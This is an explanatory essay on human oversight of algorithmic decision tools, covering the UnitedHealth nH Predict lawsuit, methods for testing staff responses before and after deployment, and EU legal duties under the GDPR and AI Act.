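In the United States, many people over 65 get Medicare, their public health insurance, through plans run by private companies. These plans often pay for a stay in a nursing facility after hospital treatment, and the insurer decides when to stop paying. nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, estimates how long a patient will need care there by comparing the patient with others in a database. The database covers about six million people, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (2026) by Potter, a long-standing critic of the insurance industry.

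Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. *Plaintiffs’ Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that the company used AI "in place of real medical professionals" to wrongly refuse care. The lead case concerns Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. According to Potter, UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

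The news site STAT reported that managers set a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, according to Healthcare Finance News. The lawsuit's most important allegation for a study of human behaviour is that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the prediction, according to ClassAction.org's *UnitedHealth Group’s ‘Flawed’ AI Model Wrongfully Denies Elderly Patients Post-Acute Care Coverage*.

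If such a target applied to each patient, a prediction of 17 days would leave a margin of about four hours. If it applied to an employee's average, someone with 50 such patients could allow eight or nine extra days between them. Giving one patient an extra week would leave almost no extra time for the others. In either case, a person would formally make each recommendation but have very little influence over the total number of days.

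UnitedHealth denies the central claim. In 2023 it told Healthcare Dive that it did not use nH Predict to decide coverage, and that it based those decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of each plan. In its formal reply, the *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group denies nearly all the allegations. It admits some basic facts, such as that Lokken was insured through one of its affiliates and that it did not cover the services he received after the denial.

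The best-known number in the case is a 90% error rate. Potter explains that this is the share of challenged denials that were later reversed, and that, according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At these rates, patients would challenge 200 of every 100,000 denials and win 180. Nobody would know how many of the other 99,800 were wrong, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high. The figure is also an error rate for denials, so it would measure the tool's errors only if the tool had determined those denials.

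### The position in late 2026

No court has decided whether the allegations are true. A judge dismissed most of the original claims but allowed two to proceed, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the duty of good faith that the law reads into contracts. The question is whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions.

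In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* required UnitedHealth to produce many internal records. These include documents on the evaluation, pay and discipline of the staff who recommend how long care should last, and on how the company's AI Review Board oversaw the tool. The court did not require UnitedHealth to hand over the tool's source code or data. Such an order means the documents are relevant to the dispute, but it does not settle what they will prove.

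| Question | Plaintiffs' allegation | UnitedHealth's position | Court's decision so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the tool decide coverage? | It replaced doctors' judgement | It did not | Left for a later stage |
| Did staff have to follow it? | They faced targets and discipline | Denied | Ordered the release of staff records |
| Were its predictions wrong? | 90% error rate | Denied | No ruling |

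The March order also cites a 2024 US Senate report, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This is stronger evidence than individual stories, but the company adopted naviHealth's services and nH Predict together, so a stricter review process could have raised denials even if nobody had looked at a prediction. The increase also doesn't show how many of the extra denials were wrong.

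If the plaintiffs' figures are correct, the insurer's own appeal results were a warning. Its managers or its AI Review Board could have checked a random sample of unchallenged denials for the same faults. The internal records may show whether anyone did.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota has not certified the case as a class action, which would allow the plaintiffs to represent other patients. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave them until 31 December 2026 to request this and required the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. These dates may have moved, because in September the court let UnitedHealth amend its defence, gave the plaintiffs another month to name their experts, and told both sides to propose new deadlines (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). Humana, another large insurer, faces a similar lawsuit over the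 same tool (*Plaintiffs’ First Amended Class Action Complaint*, 2023).

### Judging failures in hindsight

Inquiries follow failures, so they have no comparison group. Other offices may have kept risk scores from staff or set savings targets without ruining anyone, and nobody would have investigated them. To estimate how much these practices raise the chance of disaster, researchers would need to choose offices without knowing the outcomes, then compare those that used a practice with those that did not.

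Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Suppose a ministry receives 200 worried memos a year and two of them foresee a scandal. An inquiry will find those two and ask why nobody acted, without considering the other 198. This is a fair defence for a minister who misses one memo. It is a weaker defence for the Dutch government, which received similar warnings from several sources over eight years and could easily have tested them by comparing the size of parents' errors with the size of their debts. It hardly applies to Robodebt, because the 2014 legal advice concerned what the law already required.

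These records can be unreliable. The first Dutch inquiry found that ministries had given it information slowly and sometimes incompletely. Witnesses also had a reason to recall knowing little. In a lawsuit, each side presents the facts that help its case.

Even the number of people harmed can remain uncertain. At least 20,000 of the parents the Dutch finance ministry compensated had no real claim to the money, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). The article summarises reporting by the newspaper NRC, based on seven people closely involved and internal documents. If the reporting is right, the number of parents compensated is considerably higher than the number of victims.

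## What to study before deployment, and how

In the Netherlands, most warnings about the childcare allowance reached ministers after parents had fallen into debt. An organisation can look for faults before it launches a tool and before anyone is harmed. Many of these faults depend on how staff respond to the tool and what managers ask of those staff.

### Seven factors to examine

| Factor | How to test it | Warning sign |
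|---|---|---|
| Information that staff have and the tool lacks | Record staff's own estimates before they see a score, and check whether adding them improves the tool's predictions | The estimates add nothing, or they add a lot but staff abandon them after seeing the score |
| Overlap between the tool's evidence and theirs | Run the tool silently and see how often staff had already acted | The tool is accurate mainly on cases that staff had already noticed |
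| Response to wrong output | Plant errors in test cases | Staff make the tool's mistakes much more often than they would unaided |
| Workload and time pressure | Compare responses to equally serious alerts on busy and quiet days | Staff act on fewer of them as the number of alerts rises |
| Blame for overrides | Compare overrides in each direction and interview staff in confidence | Staff seldom override when doing so could expose them to criticism |
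| What managers reward | Read targets and appraisal forms, then watch people work | Overrides stop just short of a quota, or staff edit data after seeing a score |
| Changes in use and unaided skill | Stagger the rollout and test staff without the tool | The benefit shrinks, or practised users do worse unaided than people who never had the tool |

A warning sign can have an innocent cause. For example, pretrial officers might often override recommendations to release but rarely override those to detain. They may fear blame for a release that goes wrong, or they may be correcting a tool that is too lenient. The agency could tell a random half of its officers that reviewers will examine needless detentions as closely as failed releases. If those officers begin to override in both directions, fear of blame was probably part of the cause.

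### A baseline and a silent run

Before launch, an organisation should measure how often its staff are right without the tool, how long they take and which cases they get wrong. It can also have two caseworkers separately assess the same 50 closed files. If they nearly always agree, inconsistency is not much of a problem, and the tool will have to help in some other way.

The baseline should include cases that nobody would normally check. In the invented benefit office, 20 of the 880 claims that the tool did not flag were wrong. A random sample of 200 unflagged claims would contain four or five wrong ones on average, though any number from one to eight would be unsurprising. The office would learn that it was missing errors, but only roughly how many.

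Silent deployment means running the tool on real cases and recording its outputs without showing them to the people who decide. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) note in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that, during a trial, this lets researchers know what the tool would have recommended in cases where staff did not see its output.

Suppose a hospital runs a tool silently for three months, without showing staff its flags. It flags 400 patients, of whom 240 have the disease, so 60% of its flags are right. But doctors had already begun treating 220 of those 240 before the tool flagged them. Only 20 of the other 180 flags were right, so staff would have had to respond to nine flags to find each new patient. Hospitals could have found a similar weakness in the first Epic sepsis model by running a silent trial.

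If staff record their own estimates during the silent run, the organisation can also calculate how much a formula would improve on those estimates by combining them with the score. That improvement is a rough ceiling on what staff could gain from the tool. Their actual gain will depend on how they respond to its output, which the silent run doesn't test.

A silent run also raises an ethical problem, because the tool may correctly flag a patient in danger when no one treating the patient will see the alert. The hospital could ask a doctor from another ward to check the few highest scores each day. But if that doctor intervenes often, the run is no longer silent, and the hospital has started using a tool it hasn't yet tested.

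### Planted errors

To find out whether staff notice the tool's mistakes, an organisation can give some of them test cases with a wrong recommendation and give others the same cases with no recommendation. Suppose 60% of staff who see the wrong recommendation accept it, and 20% of those who see no recommendation make the same mistake. The recommendation then accounts for 40 percentage points of the error rate, and training staff to trust the tool less could remove at most those 40 points.

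The best source of errors for the test is the silent run, because the tool actually made them. Errors a researcher invents may be easier to spot, as may have happened in Qazi and colleagues' trial with the traffic-light ratings. The file also needs to contain something that contradicts the recommendation. Otherwise even an ideal user would accept the error, and the test can't measure vigilance.

Planted errors need to be rare, or staff will become suspicious. If 40 caseworkers each review 200 files and 1% of the recommendations are planted errors, each person will see two. That is far too few to rank individuals, but the office will have 80 responses in total, which is enough to judge the group. The office should also count how often staff reject correct recommendations, because otherwise someone who ignored the tool would get the best score.

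These tests are safest on closed files. Airports test screeners during live work by inserting images of prohibited items into X-rays of passengers' bags, but the screener learns within seconds that the item was not real. An office that tested staff on live claims would need to correct each planted error before it stopped someone's payment. Staff should know that tests take place and that managers will not use them to punish anyone. Knowing this will probably make them more careful, so the results may be somewhat better than their everyday performance.

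### Override logs linked to outcomes

Once staff are using the tool, the organisation should record each recommendation, the final decision, the reason for any override and any change to the data after the score appeared. It then needs to add the outcome of each case, because an override rate alone doesn't show whether staff were right.

If the outcome will never be known, an expert can review a random sample of files without seeing the recommendation or the decision. The sample should include both decisions that followed the recommendation and decisions that overrode it.

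Suppose staff receive 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and override 100 of them. The expert reviews 50 overrides and finds that 30 were right, then reviews 50 decisions that followed the tool and finds that 45 were right. Scaled up, staff corrected about 60 of the tool's mistakes and introduced about 40 of their own. They also accepted about 90 wrong recommendations. A manager who studied only the overrides would try to prevent the 40 mistakes and might never hear of the 90. (With samples this small, all three numbers are approximate.)

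### Four effects of repeated use

Staff may treat a tool differently after using it for several months. Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that separate a tool's first impact from later changes in behaviour. Take an invented office where chance decided who had the tool and when. In the fifth month, its caseworkers perform as follows:

| Access to the tool | Correct decisions in month 5 |
|---|---|
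| Never had it | 80% |
| Received it for the first time in month 5 | 88% |
| Had it from month 1 onwards | 83% |
| Had it for months 1 to 4, then lost it | 76% |

The global effect is the difference between people who have always had the tool and people who never had it. Here it is 83 − 80 = 3 percentage points. A manager can use it to judge how much the tool helps once everyone is used to it.

The immediate effect is the difference between first-time users and people who never had the tool, which is 88 − 80 = 8 points. The habituation effect is the difference between long-term users and first-time users, which is 83 − 88 = −5 points. The global effect is the sum of the two, here 3 points. Managers who ran a one-month pilot in this office would see a gain of about 8 points and expect too much from the tool.

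The skilling effect is the difference in performance between people who have just lost the tool and people who never had it. Here it is 76 − 80 = −4 points, which would suggest deskilling of the kind that researchers have looked for in colonoscopy. A positive figure would mean that people had learned something from the tool. On these numbers, the office gains 3 points when the tool is working and loses 4 when it is not, so it still benefits overall unless the tool is out of service more than 43% of the time. Deskilling could do more damage if it also made staff worse at noticing the tool's errors, but the long-term users' 83% already includes any such damage up to month 5.

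How a tool's effect changes over time suggests what to do. If the tool does harm at first and helps later, staff could practise on closed files before using it on open ones, or the developer could make it easier to learn. If the benefit fades, Wang and Baiocchi suggest further training, or showing recommendations only where they are most likely to help. They also recommend interviews, since researchers cannot tell from the numbers whether the benefit faded because staff came to accept every recommendation or because they stopped paying attention.

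Comparing groups in the same month also avoids the common mistake of blaming the whole fall in a tool's effect on habituation. Suppose the effect was 10 points in month 1 and had fallen to 3 by month 5, while the immediate effect fell from 10 points to 8. Repeated use then accounts for only 5 of the 7 points lost. The immediate effect may have fallen because the caseworkers without the tool had gained experience or because the cases had changed.

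### The stepped double wedge

Estimating all four effects requires people with different histories of access to the tool. In a standard stepped wedge trial, which many hospitals know, groups start a treatment at different times. Wang and Baiocchi's stepped double wedge also has groups that stop at different times, one group that always has the tool, and one that never does.

They derive the group sizes that minimise the worst-case error. By their formula, a trial with 100 caseworkers and five periods would have about 15 people who never get the tool and 12 who always have it. In each of the four later periods, 10 to 12 people would start using the tool and 7 to 9 would stop. The starting groups are larger because researchers need them to estimate both the immediate and the habituation effects, while the stopping groups directly help estimate only the skilling effect.

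A hospital could run this by storing a schedule for each doctor, so that the software shows or hides its recommendation according to who has opened the file. If doctors discuss the tool with colleagues or compete for the same intensive-care beds, one doctor's access could affect another's decisions. The hospital would then have to assign whole wards or sites instead, which requires a much larger trial. The design also assumes that the tool stays the same throughout. That rules out most language-model assistants, whose answers depend on what each user types and may adapt to the user over time.

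Few researchers have measured changes in behaviour. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials published between January 2023 and June 2026. In all of them, at least some people used a tool more than once, but only 51 trials (19%) examined whether its effect changed with repeated use or lingered after its removal. An AI research assistant found and classified the trials, and one of the researchers checked the classifications. She corrected 36 of them on this point, so the figure of 51 rests largely on one person's judgement. Even if the true number were twice as high, most trials would not have examined the question.

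### How a trial can change the behaviour it measures

The most convenient trial shows the tool for a random half of cases and hides it for the rest, so every member of staff works both with and without it. Raji and Liu argue that this can change how people respond to the tool. A judge who sees a score in only half of her cases may ignore it to treat all defendants alike, but might rely on it if she saw it in every case.

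Suppose that in 30 of every 100 cases, a tool recommends bail for a defendant whom the judge would otherwise release, and that it never recommends the reverse. When they disagree, the judge follows the tool 40% of the time if she sees its score in half of her cases, and 60% of the time if she sees it in all of them. A trial that randomised cases, showing her the score in half of them, would find that the tool raises the use of bail by 12 percentage points. A trial that compared a judge who always had the tool with an otherwise identical judge who never had it would find an increase of 18 points, which is the figure a court needs if it plans to use the tool everywhere.

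A trial can also overstate the tool's effect. If judges respond less when they see too many high-risk flags, showing the tool in only half of cases will make it look more effective than it would be in full use, because judges will see fewer flags. The threshold also affects the number of flags, so an organisation should run its trial with the threshold it intends to use.

Raji and Liu tested these ideas on interim data from Dane County, where one judge saw the assessment only in even-numbered cases. They simulated several judges with different levels of access to it. The estimated effect on decisions changed by up to a factor of 10 for non-white women but hardly changed for white men. Even a tenfold change may be small in absolute terms if the original effect was very small, and the researchers had to assume how the simulated judges would behave. The results show how much a trial could mislead,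 but they don't establish whether the Dane County trial did.

An earlier analysis of the Dane County data found no sign that one case affected the next. Raji and Liu point out that the test reshuffled the order of cases. If the judge was responding to the overall share of cases with a score, which was always about half, reshuffling would not reveal it.

Wang and Baiocchi calculated how large this error might be. In one of their models, people agree with a tool more often as they get used to it, whether or not it is right. Suppose the tool is right 80% of the time and constant use would eventually raise agreement by 20 percentage points. Of every 100 extra agreements, 80 are right and 20 are wrong, a net gain of 60, so constant use adds 12 points of accuracy through habit alone. In a trial where staff see the tool in half of cases, they develop only half the habit, and the trial misses 6 of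 those points. This model assumes that staff cannot tell good advice from bad. With real experts, growing deference could lower accuracy, and the same kind of trial would then understate the harm.

The double wedge avoids this error but has fewer people in each comparison, so chance affects its results more. The table shows how many decision-makers the double wedge needed in simulations before it estimated the average global effect more accurately than a trial that randomises cases.

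| How behaviour changes with use | Weak change (0.05) | Moderate change (0.1) | Strong change (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People agree with the tool more | 3,678 | 833 | 175 |
| People lose trust as they see errors | Never in the simulations | Never in the simulations | 5,827 |
| People learn when the tool is right | 1,247 | 260 | Any number tested |

In the second row, the size of the change also depends on how often the tool is wrong. People have few reasons to lose trust in an accurate tool, so the simpler trial rarely gives a very inaccurate result.

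### Cost, small samples and ethics

The median trial in Wang and Baiocchi's review had 89 decision-makers, fewer than most of the numbers in the table. If an organisation of that size only wants to know the global effect, it would usually do better to give the tool permanently to a random half of its staff. No one then has a mix of cases with and without the tool, and everyone contributes to the estimate throughout. In the double wedge with 100 caseworkers, only about 27 would contribute to that estimate in the last period.

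Small effects on skill are particularly hard to detect. Suppose each caseworker in that trial decides 50 files in the last period, when nine people have just lost the tool and 15 have never had it. If the true loss were 4 points, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 5 points either way, even if all the caseworkers started with equal skill. Combining several periods would help, but an office with 12 staff would learn little about skill from such a trial unless it joined with other offices.

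It makes sense to run the cheapest tests first. A silent run mostly takes analysts' time and may show that the tool is not worth buying. Testing 40 people on closed files for two hours each takes 80 hours of staff time, which is little for a large agency but a lot for a small charity. A staged rollout can cost less than it seems, because few organisations can train everyone at once. Choosing the order by lottery provides a comparison group at little extra cost.

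Until there is good evidence that a tool helps, nobody knows whether cases are better off with it or without it, and several past trials found no detectable benefit. Some managers will still feel that it is wrong to withhold a promising tool from half of their cases, and that objection is strong once such evidence exists. The organisation should decide in advance what size of harm or benefit would end the trial early.

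Taking a tool away from people who depend on it is harder to justify, because the purpose is to find out whether they have become worse at their jobs. A hospital could test staff without the tool on past scans, or on live scans that a second doctor also checks. Using past scans is safer but less realistic. Staff also need a guarantee that their results won't affect their pay or promotion. Otherwise they will have a reason to prepare for the test and hide how they normally work.

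### Legal duties in the European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that the law authorises. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, so implementers should check the text in force.

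The word "solely" makes staff behaviour legally important. European data protection authorities have said that a token human check does not exempt a decision from Article 22. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The benefit office that accepted every flag without reading the file might therefore be making automated decisions under the law, even though a person approved each one. Override logs and tests with planted errors would provide evidence of whether staff actually check the system's output.

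The EU's AI Act sets more detailed duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Under *Article 14* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, and interpret and override the system's output.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the systems, tell staff before using them in the workplace, and tell people when the systems help to make decisions about them. They must keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months. Six months may be too short to evaluate overrides, since the outcome of a child-protection decision can take two years to appear. The logs may also omit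 the final human decision.

Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain lenders and insurers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* lists six elements of the assessment: how the organisation will use the system, for how long and how often, whom it may affect, what harm it could do, how people will oversee it, and what the organisation will do if harm occurs. The organisation must send the results to the market surveillance authority. It must describe its human oversight, but Article 27 does not explicitly require evidence that the oversight works.

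None of these three articles applied at the start of December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them.

| Type of high-risk system | Articles | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, benefits and policing | 14, 26 and, for some users, 27 | 2 December 2027 |
| Parts of regulated products, such as medical devices | 14 and 26 | 2 August 2028 |
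| Older systems intended for public authorities | As above | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that is kept up to date. For systems already in use before the new dates, the duties begin only if the design changes significantly, except that public authorities must comply by 2030. A private company therefore has a reason not to make major improvements to an old tool, because it could avoid the duties by leaving the tool unchanged.

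The same regulation weakened a duty that already applied. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### Whether people can do what oversight rules ask

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that they wrongly assume people will notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes. Research suggests that people generally cannot do this reliably. Green also argued that the policies do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms and to blame front-line staff when the algorithms fail.

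He proposed shifting the burden to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. That evidence would need to include results from the kinds of tests described above. The public could then review and approve the decision.

Other scholars accept much of the diagnosis but see more scope for improving oversight. Johann Laux's *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues for designing institutions so that others check overseers' work, because overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), by Sarah Sterz and colleagues, sets out what an effective overseer needs: the power to change the result, access to the relevant facts, self-control and suitable intentions. An implementer can check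 for the first two quite easily. An officer with a 15% limit on overrides has only partial power to change results, and Dutch staff who did not know why the software had selected a family were missing relevant facts.

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price pointed out in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that people serve purposes besides correcting errors. A claimant may want someone to hear her explanation even if that person is no more accurate than the software. This is a good reason to keep a person involved, but Green's objection still applies where a government has promised that the person will catch mistakes.

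The evidence on whether people catch mistakes is more encouraging than Green's argument suggests. Child-protection staff in Allegheny County often compensated for wrong scores, although the doctors in the experiments with an invented disease kept trusting meaningless labels. Whether oversight works seems to depend on what information people have and how much freedom they have to use it, so it is hard to defend a law based on the assumption that oversight always works or never works.

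Green's requirement for evidence would also delay tools that help people. If a tool would prevent injuries to children, a year of testing leaves some children unprotected. A staged rollout leaves fewer unprotected because some families benefit from the first day, but it exposes those families to harm if the tool turns out to be a bad one.
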